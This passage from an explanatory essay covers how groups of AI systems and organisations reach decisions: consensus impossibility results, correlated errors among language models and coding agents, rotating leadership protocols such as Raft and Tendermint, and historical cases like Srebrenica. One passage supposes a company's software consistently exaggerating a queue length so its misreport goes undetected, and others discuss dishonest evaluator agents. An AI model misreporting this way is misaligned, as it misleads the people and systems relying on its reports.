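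The proof begins by showing that the starting votes can't always settle the outcome. Line up the possible votes of A, B and C so that neighbours differ in only one vote:

1. wait, wait, wait
2. cut, wait, wait
3. cut, cut, wait
4. cut, cut, cut

Line 1 must lead to waiting and line 4 to cutting. If the votes alone settled every outcome, two neighbouring lines would have opposite outcomes. Suppose they are lines 2 and 3, which differ only in B's vote. If B's software stops before it sends anything, A and C have the same information in both cases and must decide the same way. So at least one of the two lines can lead to either outcome, depending on which messages arrive when.

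Fischer and colleagues then show that an undecided group can always stay undecided. Suppose that delivering some waiting message would settle the outcome no matter when it arrived. There would then be a point at which the outcome depended on the order in which a single member received two messages. But the others must be able to decide without that member, in case it has died, and without it they can't know the order. They would reach the same decision either way, which is a contradiction. Any waiting message can therefore arrive at some point that leaves both outcomes possible. Repeating this for each message in turn produces a run in which every message arrives and nobody ever decides.

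Such a run takes a lot of bad luck, and Fischer and colleagues say their result doesn't make these problems unsolvable in practice. They suggest two ways around it. One is to assume something about timing. If every message from a working member arrives within a second, a member that has been silent for longer has failed, and the rest can go on without it. Ruan and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that delays have a limit only after some unknown period of disruption. Protocols designed for this assumption never produce contradictory decisions, and they reach a decision once the network settles. The other way is to use randomness. If members toss coins when the votes are split, they can reach a decision with probability 1, though nobody can say in advance how many tosses it will take.

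Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always works if more than half the members are running at the start and none stops during the vote. A roll-call before voting therefore helps, but it would not protect against a relay mast burning down during the vote.

For the power line, the question is how long C's software should wait for B's. If it gives up after 15 seconds, it will sometimes treat a slow system as a failed one and act against a vote that was on its way. But the fire may arrive before it acts if it waits until it is certain.

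### Consensus as a way of being right

None of these guarantees makes a decision correct. But voting has another attraction, which is that a group can be right more often than its members. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in 1785. In the form that Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, set out, each of n members is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k are right is

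C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Adding up the terms for every k above n/2 gives the chance that a majority is right.

Suppose five systems predict whether the fire will reach the line in time to matter, and each is right 90% of the time. Exactly three are right in 7.3% of cases, exactly four in 32.8% and all five in 59.0%, so a majority is right 99.1% of the time. The voting rules compare as follows:

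| Votes needed, out of five | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (simple majority) | 99.1% | 0.9% | never |
| Four (supermajority) | 91.9% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five (unanimity) | 59.0% | 0.001% | 41% |

A unanimous decision is almost never wrong, but the systems fail to reach one in two cases out of five. That may be fine if the default is harmless, as when five systems must all agree before a drone drops anything. It is much less attractive for the power line, where the default is dangerous.

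The gain also depends on the members being better than chance. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose that smoke misleads all five systems at once in 5% of fires. In the remaining fires they err separately, just often enough that each is still right 90% of the time overall. A majority is then right 94.9% of the time instead of 99.1%, so it makes about six times as many mistakes. All five are wrong together in one case in 20 instead of one in 100,000. When all five agree, they are wrong about one time in 15, but anyone who assumed their errors were independent would be almost certain they were right. If all the errors were shared, the majority would be right 90% of the time, the same as each system.

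Statisticians convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.4, five members are worth 1.9 independent ones and a hundred are worth 2.5. However many members join, the total never goes above 1/ρ.

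### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a separate reference program.

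Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The joint failures involved versions from both universities. One shared mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a line. If they do, the angle at the point the program treats as the middle one is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

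Voting still helped a good deal. Their later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 700 in a million for single programs and 40 in a million for groups of three that voted, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a rate of about one in a million for the groups, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

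Supporters of the method objected that the students had worked too casually. Knight and Leveson replied that the students' programs were more reliable than the critics' own, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent. They acknowledged that their experiment covered only one fairly small program and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

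In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the supplier gave little protection, since more than half of the pairs of failing programs from different agent products failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

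Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and would usually be outvoted by two better ones. Voting therefore worked well against an unusually bad program but did little about mistakes that many programs shared, and some groups of three still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model, so mixing models helped, but more than half of the possible improvement was still missing.

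### Language models that err together

Members of a group may answer questions directly instead of writing programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the second, where it would give 33%. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models' errors, measured against human ratings, were correlated there too.

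Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one, after allowing for other characteristics. Most of the shared error therefore remains when the models come from different developers. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for a second model to catch.

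These figures have a weakness as evidence about voting, because some questions have one plausible wrong answer and some may have a mistake in the answer key. Models would tend to give the same answer to those questions however different they were. Why the models are wrong together makes little difference to a vote, but it matters for the remedy, since choosing more varied models won't help with a question that misleads all of them.

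*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect voting. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to reach about 94%. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions the best single model beat the majority. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but that would not explain why the panel did no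 better than its best member.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that was available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

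Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the errors of different models in a committee overlapped little enough for voting to work. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed team of five small models beat each of its members at rough numerical estimates, but on questions with a definite right answer, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member. The benefit therefore depends on the task, and a group can learn whether voting helps only by testing its members on the kind of decision it makes. If the group knows that one member is clearly the best, it may do better to follow that member than to vote.

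Shared errors also make the 3f + 1 condition harder to meet, because f counts every faulty member, even when several fail for the same reason. Adding the county's system D would let the group tolerate one faulty member. But if D and B use the same underlying model and the same garbled input misleads both, f is 2 and the group would need seven members. Giving D its own thermal camera might therefore make it more useful than giving it a model from a different developer.

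### Agreeing on a fact and agreeing on who gives way

The jury arithmetic applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the flames will reach the line within 90 seconds. Suppose the three systems agree on all the facts, including that leaving the line live carries a 40% chance of a second fire beside the road and that cutting it carries a 30% chance of a serious crash at traffic signals that have lost power. The utility and the city may still want opposite things, because each accident would be blamed on a different party. A vote can't correct an error here, since neither is mistaken.

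Fault-tolerant protocols do not deal with this kind of disagreement. The loyal generals need a common plan, and the theory leaves out which of them would lose more men under it. In the experiment by Anand and Pappas, the agents have "no preference over which value is agreed upon". A protocol can ensure that A, B and C count the same votes and get the same result, but it contains no rule for weighing the city's risk against the utility's.

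Consensus also does not protect against a member that exaggerates consistently. If B's software tells everyone that the queue is twice its real length, all the members receive the same number and can agree on it. B has sent every message the protocol requires, so its exaggeration looks just like an honest estimate. The exaggerating managers in the model of Alonso and colleagues would go undetected in the same way.

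The voting rule determines who gives way. With a simple majority, the city loses whenever A and C both favour the cut. With unanimity, whoever prefers the default wins by refusing to agree. The companies therefore have conflicting interests over the rule as well, and they can't settle that by a vote unless they have already agreed how to count the votes. They would have to bargain over the rule beforehand or let the county impose one.

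## Rotating leadership

Rivals who can't agree on a leader can often agree to take turns. Rotation comes in three forms, which differ in when the lead passes on:

- by calendar, where it passes on a fixed date, whatever is happening at the time;
- by decision, where each new decision, or each new attempt at one, has a new leader;
- after failure, where a leader stays until the others stop hearing from it and then replace it.

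The rotating role may carry command, the right to propose, or only the right to run meetings. If A's system had command over the power line for a month, it could cut the line against B's objections, but if it only ran the meetings, it could only choose when the three discuss cutting it.

### The chair of the EU Council

Ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt laws in the Council of the European Union. Each country takes a turn holding the Council's presidency for six months, regardless of its size. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) notes that the EU treaties contain very little about the office's powers, most of which rest on lower-level rules and habit.

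The presidency sets the calendar, the order of business and the time for each item, but it can't give the other governments orders. It also maintains the negotiating text, suggests compromises and calls the vote when it judges there is enough support. In private talks known as confessionals, governments tell it what they could accept.

Häge distinguishes the presidency's power over what the Council spends time on from its power over the content of a deal. The other governments tolerate the first because a hostile president can delay an item by six months at most, but they resist the second because a biased compromise harms them directly. But delay can also change the content. In 1999 Germany put off the formal adoption of a law on scrapped cars that the governments had already informally agreed on, and used the time to assemble a blocking minority.

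Researchers disagree about how much the country chairing the EU Council shifts outcomes. Most case studies find little influence on content, but Jonas Tallberg (2006) concluded that Germany in 1999 and France in 2000 had steered major negotiations towards their own positions. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues, 2007) found that the presidency adds to a country's bargaining power, but only in the final stages. *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (Thomson, 2008) found that outcomes are significantly more favourable to the country that holds the chair when the Council adopts a law, even after controlling for other influences. Warntjen (2008) objected that both studies had compared distances between positions across different issues, which can mislead. He repeated the analysis issue by issue and still found a benefit in the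 final stages.

Häge points out that presidents choose when to finish a law, so they may complete the ones they like and leave the rest to their successors. If they do, the statistics partly reflect good timing, and better measurement of distances wouldn't solve this problem. Britain, for example, disliked a proposed law on working time and stalled it during its presidency in 1992. But countries also receive a larger share of EU money when they chair the budget negotiations, and Häge finds it puzzling that the others, who could overrule them, let this happen.

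For A, B and C, the chair's power over timing would matter most. If A's system were chairing and left B's report on the queue until last, the 90 seconds might run out before anyone heard it.

### Whose turn it is in a crisis

Calendar rotation leaves it to chance who leads when something goes wrong. In June 2008, Vaïsse's *Seen from America* described the EU presidency as little more than a "power to persuade". France held the presidency when Russia and Georgia went to war that August. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, flew to Moscow and Tbilisi on 12 August and got both sides to accept a ceasefire plan. He had no authority to commit the other 26 members, but their foreign ministers endorsed the plan the next day. Its wording was loose enough for Russia to keep troops in parts of Georgia outside the two breakaway regions until October.

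A rotating chair can evidently act fast. It is less clear how much Sarkozy owed to the office and how much to France's weight as a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. France had taken over from Slovenia on 1 July. This was its twelfth presidency, according to the Institut Delors' *How much room for maneuver does an EU Presidency have?*. If the war had started six weeks earlier, the task would have fallen to Slovenia, which was holding the presidency for the first time.

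The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gave two bodies a long-term chair. The European Council, where heads of government meet, elects a president for two and a half years, renewable once. A High Representative chairs the foreign ministers' meetings. In most other areas the chair still rotates. Häge gives two reasons for the change. Enlargement reduced the benefits of rotation and multiplied its problems, and long-term strategy and drawn-out foreign disputes suffer when the person in charge changes every six months. The Georgia war wasn't a reason, because governments had signed the treaty before it began.

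A handover can also fail outright. Yugoslavia's collective presidency, which had one member from each of the country's six republics and two provinces, commanded the army. The chair passed to the next member in a fixed order every May. In 1991 it was the turn of Croatia's member, Stjepan Mesić. The vote to confirm him should have been a formality, but Serbia and its allies refused their support, and he received four of the eight votes, one short of a majority. The chair stayed empty for more than six weeks, during which Slovenia and Croatia declared independence and the army began fighting in Slovenia. Mesić took office around 1 July under pressure from European mediators.

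Yugoslavia was already breaking up, and a smooth handover probably wouldn't have saved it. But the fixed order gave Croatia little protection, because the other members could stop its turn from starting. If A, B and C rotate the lead, each turn should begin automatically.

### Command by the day

Ancient writers describe armies that rotated command. According to Herodotus, ten Athenian generals each commanded for a day in turn before the battle of Marathon in 490 BC. Those who wanted to fight gave their days to Miltiades, who nevertheless waited for his own day to attack. Many historians doubt this account, partly because the polemarch Callimachus was probably still the overall commander.

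Polybius blames daily rotation of command for Rome's defeat by Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BC. The two consuls commanded on alternate days. Paullus thought the ground unsuitable, but Varro led the army out when his day came. Polybius was close to Paullus's family, however, and some historians suspect that he shifted the blame. His account is not strong evidence, but it illustrates a real danger. When command alternates, an opponent can wait for the more reckless leader's turn, and a cautious leader can only delay a determined colleague.

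### Replacing a leader that has failed

Computer scientists have worked out handovers in much more detail. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, present Raft, a protocol that keeps identical records on several computers, typically five. One computer leads. It decides what enters the record and in what order, and the others copy it. The lead changes only after a failure:

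1. The leader regularly sends the others a short signal, called a heartbeat.
2. Each of the others runs a timer that restarts with every heartbeat. Its length is random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds.
3. A computer whose timer runs out treats the leader as failed. It opens a new numbered term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
4. Each computer has one vote per term. It gives this to the first candidate that asks, provided that the candidate's record is at least as up to date as its own.
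5. A candidate with votes from a majority of all the computers becomes leader. If the votes split, the timers run out again and a new term begins.

Because the timers are random, one computer usually asks for votes before the others' timers run out, so split votes are rare.

When a leader loses contact and then returns, its messages carry an old term number, so the others reject them. It steps down when it receives a message with a newer number. C's software could use the same method to reject late orders from a fire officer whose radio had recovered.

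The voting condition keeps earlier decisions from being lost. An entry becomes final only after a majority has stored it, and a new leader also needs votes from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one computer, and that computer would refuse to vote for a candidate that lacks the entry.

Ongaro and Ousterhout first tried ranking the candidates, but gave this up because a lower-ranked computer that stood for election too soon could undo progress towards choosing a leader, and each fix created new problems. A ranked list of people who may order the cut would avoid these problems if C's software alone kept the time.

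Raft assumes that computers may crash but otherwise follow its rules. A computer that broke them could vote twice in the same term and help elect two leaders. Raft also doesn't require leadership to rotate, so a leader that never fails can lead indefinitely. It therefore suits one company's computers better than systems from three rival developers.

### A new proposer for each decision

Tendermint is a protocol for members without a common owner, some of which may lie. It runs several blockchains, which are shared records that many organisations maintain together. Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic (2018), in *The latest gossip on BFT consensus*, describe how the right to propose passes from member to member as a matter of routine, even when nothing has failed:

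1. Every member works out from the same rota whose turn it is. A member with more voting power gets proportionally more turns.
2. The proposer sends its proposal to everyone.
3. Members that receive a valid proposal in time cast a preliminary vote for it. Otherwise they cast a blank vote.
4. A member that sees more than two-thirds of the voting power behind the proposal casts a final vote for it.
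5. The proposal passes once more than two-thirds of the voting power has cast final votes for it. If time runs out first, the next member on the rota proposes, with longer time limits.

Changing proposers partway through a decision could produce two contradictory outcomes. To prevent this, a member that has cast a final vote supports only that proposal from then on, unless it receives proof that more than two-thirds of the group has since backed another. Each new proposer must also resubmit the latest proposal that it saw win the preliminary vote, so an unfinished decision carries over to the new proposer.

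*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol in which each new leader collects reports from the other members on the latest proposal known to have won a quorum. With seven members, two of which may be faulty, the leader waits for five reports. It builds on the most recent proposal reported and then gathers three rounds of votes.

*Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) explains that PBFT, an earlier protocol, keeps the same leader while all goes well. Yin and colleagues argue that the procedure for replacing leaders in such protocols is complicated and prone to bugs. In HotStuff, a new leader follows the same steps as an established one, so changing leaders often adds little overhead.

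Even specialists can get these rules wrong. *Fast Tendermint* (August 2026) proposed a faster version of the protocol. *Revisiting Fast Tendermint* (October 2026) reported that this version could violate agreement and proposed two fixes.

### What a bad turn costs

Suppose seven systems vote on the power line and two are faulty, the most a group of seven can tolerate. A faulty system proposes nothing when its turn comes. The group waits 10 seconds for the first proposer and doubles the wait after each failure, a method Yin and colleagues suggest. If the two faulty systems have the first two turns, the group loses 10 + 20 = 30 seconds, a third of its decision window.

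The group may need to lengthen the wait even in an emergency. If a working proposer needs 15 seconds and the limit stays at 10, the group will replace every proposer before it can finish, and will never decide. Tendermint adds a fixed amount to the wait each turn instead of doubling it. If that amount were five seconds, the same two failures would take 10 + 15 = 25 seconds.

If the group knows that 10 seconds is always enough, it can keep the limit fixed. Suppose it also draws each proposer at random from all seven, regardless of earlier draws. A draw is bad with probability 2/7, so the expected number of bad turns before a good one is

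(2/7) ÷ (5/7) = 0.4

and the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 seconds. The average hides some much worse cases, because the same faulty system can come up repeatedly. At least three bad draws in a row, costing 30 seconds or more, occur with probability (2/7)³, or about 2.3%. If the group instead shuffled the seven systems and worked through the list, it could never lose more than 20 seconds, and would lose 3.3 on average.

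*SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of research on Tendermint, explains that an attacker who knows the order of proposers can knock each one offline when its turn comes. One remedy is to choose proposers by a cryptographic lottery, whose results nobody can predict far ahead but everyone can check.

The survey also reports how much failed proposers can slow a real system. Researchers ran Tendermint on 128 computers around the world and then crashed 42 of them, just under a third. The system kept working, but its speed fell from 438 transactions per second to 164. Most of the delay when a crashed computer was due to propose came from waiting for time limits to expire.

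### Doing without a leader

A lost turn delays the group longer when its members are language models, which may take many seconds to write an answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out two weaknesses of having one leader propose at a time. If several leaders in a row are faulty, each wastes a round. The members may also accept a mediocre proposal even though one of them has a better answer.

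The DecentLLMs system has no leader. Worker agents all answer the question at once, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits how far a dishonest minority can shift the result. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

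On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated that a system in which a leader needs two-thirds of the votes would get 64 right, and one in which it needs a majority would get 50. They didn't run those systems, but assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still pass, which with nine workers would be the fourth best and the fifth best respectively. Real leaders would sometimes propose better answers. Most of the evaluators were also more capable models than the workers, which may explain some of the gain.

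The speed comparison has a similar weakness. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were faulty, while the leader-based systems took longer with each faulty agent. But Jo and Park simulated the message patterns of the leader-based systems and assumed that the faulty agents led first, so the result describes the worst case and doesn't show how often it would occur.

In another test, eight honest evaluators could select a correct answer until the number of dishonest ones reached seven. But 221 seconds is more than twice the time available for the power line decision. The approach also helps most when there are many answers of different quality, and there are only two options for the power line. It might be more useful to the county before the fire season, for comparing several evacuation plans.

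### What rotation protects

Rotation appeals to rival developers mainly because none of them controls the agenda permanently. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi show the limits of this protection in Tendermint, a blockchain consensus protocol. A proposer that leaves out an unwelcome transaction usually only delays it, because a later proposer can include it. Keeping it out for good takes at least a third of the voting power. But each block of transactions also records the final votes on the previous block, and if its proposer leaves out one of those votes, nobody can add it later.

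Rotation therefore protects members against wrongs that the next leader can correct. It would work well for deciding which drone flies where, since a company that loses out today can make up for it tomorrow. It offers much less protection when the decision is about the power line. If A's system has command during the fire and cuts the power while the road is full, giving B's system the next turn won't help the people in the cars.

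The developers would also have to decide who gets a turn. The EU gives Germany and Malta one turn each, while Tendermint allocates turns by voting power. If every connected system had a turn, a developer could lead more often by connecting more systems, so it would be safer to give turns to developers rather than systems.

Handover is the main difficulty with rotating leadership. Raft and HotStuff pass on a record of votes, which is exact and fairly small. Much of what a leader learns is harder to transfer. After a month in charge, A's system might have learned that B's estimates of the queue run high on Fridays, and B's system might discount A's notes about this. The EU reduces this problem by having three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme. A, B and C could keep a shared log and let the next leader follow the current one's work for a few days before taking over.

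### Suspending a turn

When a leader stops responding, a timer can end its turn without anyone judging its conduct. Some Tendermint blockchains also remove a member for a set period if its votes are missing from too many recent blocks. Both rules are harder to abuse than a vote on whether a member deserves its turn, although an attacker can still trigger them by cutting an honest member off from the network.

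A leader that responds but shouldn't be leading, perhaps because it has a direct interest in the decision, is harder to deal with. Häge reports the political scientist Mareike Kleine's argument that a presidency which wants a concession for itself can't credibly judge whether to grant it, and so tends to keep the matter off the agenda. But decisions about a fire can't be postponed. All three companies have something at stake in the power line, so passing the turn to another company wouldn't solve the problem, and the decision should go to someone outside the rota.

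A turn may also be due to end in the middle of an emergency. It would usually be sensible to postpone the handover until the decision window closes, because a new leader would have to catch up while the fire approached. But the current leader shouldn't be able to order the postponement, since it could then stay in charge by declaring one emergency after another. Its successor shouldn't decide either, since it could refuse a needed postponement to take over sooner. Only somebody who gains nothing from the decision should be able to suspend or extend a turn, and each suspension or extension should expire after a few minutes.

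If the members decide whether to replace a leader, they should have to name the successor in the same vote. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so a failed vote leaves the chancellor in office. The vote in Yugoslavia, by contrast, left nobody in the chair. A leader should be free to give up its own turn, as Miltiades' colleagues supposedly did, as long as it is clear who takes over.

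A vote could take too long when fire threatens the power line, so the county would need to make a rule beforehand. The rule might suspend the rota whenever flames come within a set distance of the line and put the fire officer in charge until the danger has passed. A's drones would normally report the distance. If A could gain from suspending another company's turn, the county should also require confirmation from a sensor that A doesn't control.

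## Deciding when time is short

A group can't spend its whole decision window deciding. It first has to confirm the danger, and once it has decided it needs time to act. If the members exchange views in rounds, they will be in time only when

detection time + (rounds × seconds per round) + time to act ≤ decision window

Suppose A's drones need 10 seconds to confirm that the fire is heading for the power line, and C's software needs 20 seconds to check an order and open the switch. That leaves 60 of the 90 seconds. At 15 seconds per round, A, B and C have time for four rounds, with nothing to spare.

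### How long agreement takes

Four rounds would often be enough for language models to agree. Ruan and colleagues measured how quickly models from three developers (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) converged on an answer when they could read one another's reasoning between rounds. On average they took 2.0 rounds for school arithmetic problems, 2.3 for multiple-choice exam questions and 4.1 for competition mathematics.

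The length of a round is a bigger problem. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average time per round gives a rough total:

| Type of problem | Rounds | Total if the group waits for all three models | Total if it waits for the faster two |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 2.0 | 30 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Exam questions | 2.3 | 104 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Competition mathematics | 4.1 | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |

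If the group waits for every model, only the arithmetic fits into 60 seconds. If it goes ahead once two have answered, the exam questions fit too, as long as this doesn't add rounds. Permanently leaving out one slow model wouldn't help much, because the slowest model varied. On the arithmetic problems it was DeepSeek in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%. If A, B and C went ahead without their slowest member, they would also lose its information as well as its vote. If that member were B's software, they would decide without data on the cars.

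An early majority can also change. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two of three agents answer 17, then one corrects its mistake and the majority shifts to 13. Their protocol can therefore require an answer to keep its support for two rounds in a row, which delays the decision by at least one round. The discussion may be worth the delay. A small Llama model solved 3% of the competition problems alone and 54% after reading DeepSeek's reasoning, while DeepSeek's accuracy barely changed after it read Llama's.

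These averages come from questions with a right answer, and the models had no stake in which answer the group chose. A group that plans for the average will be late in many harder cases, and members that want different things may need far more than four rounds.

### Two keys over Bosnia

In 1993 the United Nations had peacekeepers in Bosnia, and NATO had aircraft overhead. On 9 August NATO's governing council approved a "dual key" for air strikes, under which both the UN's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe had to agree to each strike. The UN had good reason to want a key, since its lightly armed soldiers would suffer any retaliation. The UN also distinguished air strikes from close air support, which was only for defending peacekeepers under attack.

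On 6 July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica, one of six "safe areas" that the UN had promised to protect. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) describes how the Dutch battalion in the town had to send each request for aircraft through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb. The Sarajevo headquarters turned down the battalion's requests of 6 to 8 July. On 9 July the UN warned the Serbs that NATO aircraft would respond if they attacked a blocking position that the Dutch were setting up south of the town.

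Serb infantry advanced the next evening, and the Dutch commander asked for aircraft again. The headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo approved the request. The aircraft could be ready within an hour and could operate at night. In Zagreb, the force commander accepted that the Serbs had violated the warning but decided to wait until morning, because bombing in the dark could kill people on his own side. By then the Dutch commander also thought that the blocking position would hold and that aircraft would be of little use that night.

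On 11 July the Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers by about 07:00, waiting for air strikes that they thought NATO would launch automatically, while their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack. The battalion appears to have sent a request at 07:45. A further request may have reached Sarajevo half an hour late because it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax lines were down. Staff in Sarajevo had a request by about 10:00, asked for more targets and were ready to forward the request to Zagreb at about 10:45. Meanwhile the aircraft, airborne since 06:00, had to return to Italy to refuel. The Serbs resumed their attack at about 11:00, and Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's civilian representative, approved close air support at 12:17.

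Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40, ten minutes after the town fell. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages, and the Dutch defence minister asked the UN to call off the aircraft, which it did. In the following days, Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys.

The timings suggest that the UN and NATO spent little of that last morning trying to agree, although former decision-makers who met in 2015 agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Of the seven hours between the first request and the bombs, it took about three to get a request through Tuzla and Sarajevo, one and a half to decide in Zagreb, and nearly two and a half to get aircraft back over the town. NATO's aircraft were in the air before the battalion asked for them. Most of the delay came from passing requests up the UN's long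 chain of command, and from aircraft running low on fuel in the meantime.

A shorter chain would have made little difference on 10 July, because the request had reached the top and the force commander chose to wait. The Serbs already held 30 Dutch soldiers. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that General Rupert Smith, the UN's commander in Bosnia, had argued for more aggressive action and had given the example of Serbs taking hostages to prevent air strikes. The UN was divided over whether its first aim was to protect the town or its own soldiers. A single commander with the same fears would presumably have waited too. Under the dual key, NATO couldn't act without the UN, so the UN's fears held NATO back as well.

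As with Foch in 1918, the governments changed the arrangement only after a disaster. At a meeting in London on 21 July 1995 they threatened a much larger response to any attack on Goražde, another safe area. The Secretary-General had kept the UN's authority over air strikes for himself, but within a week he delegated it to the force commander. On 28 August a shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. General Smith, standing in for the force commander, approved the strikes for the UN that day, and NATO began a bombing campaign on 30 August.

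Two organisations still had to agree, but both now wanted the strikes, military officers now decided for the UN, and fewer peacekeepers were within reach of the Serbs. These changes came together, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered most. It does show that two organisations can both approve action within a day when they share an aim.

### Choosing targets over Kosovo

When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo from 24 March to 10 June 1999, it had no outside partner to consult, but its 19 members took decisions by consensus. They approved the campaign in phases rather than voting on each target. The first phase covered air defences, and on 27 March they widened the campaign to other military targets. They never formally approved the third phase, which covered targets in Belgrade, but they let NATO's secretary general and its supreme commander, Wesley Clark, strike many of those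 targets.

A few governments reviewed the sensitive targets individually. Washington, London and Paris could each delay a strike, sometimes for days. Commanders complained that governments withdrew approval when aircraft were already on their way. The French president, Jacques Chirac, later said that Belgrade still had bridges because France had objected to bombing them.

Consensus therefore caused some of the delay, but disagreement about aims would have slowed decisions under any arrangement. Many leaders had expected Yugoslavia to give in within days and had not agreed on what to do if it held out. Clark gave priority to attacking Serb forces in Kosovo, while his air commander, Michael Short, wanted heavy strikes on Belgrade from the start. They argued about this throughout the campaign, although both were American generals in a single chain of command. Clark could overrule Short and decide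 what the aircraft did next, but that did not resolve which of them was right.

Slow approval also had a benefit, since NATO needed its members' bases and airspace, and all 19 stayed in the campaign until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw. They had time because many of the targets were buildings and bridges, which would still be there the next day. Slow approval worked much less well for choosing targets among moving troops. The wildfire poses the same problem, because the fire keeps moving even though the power line doesn't.

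### Groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether a group works faster when all its information passes through one member. In 1951 Harold Leavitt seated five men around a table with partitions between them. Each had a card with several symbols, and the men passed notes to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. In the "wheel" groups, four men could write only to the fifth, while in the "circle" groups each man could write only to his two neighbours. At their best, the wheel groups were faster than the circle groups, and they needed fewer notes. The men in the circle groups enjoyed the work more.

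Marvin Shaw reviewed the experiments in 1964 and found that groups with a central member were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, but more open groups were faster in all 18 comparisons on complex problems. Shaw thought this was because the central member receives more messages and demands than one person can handle.

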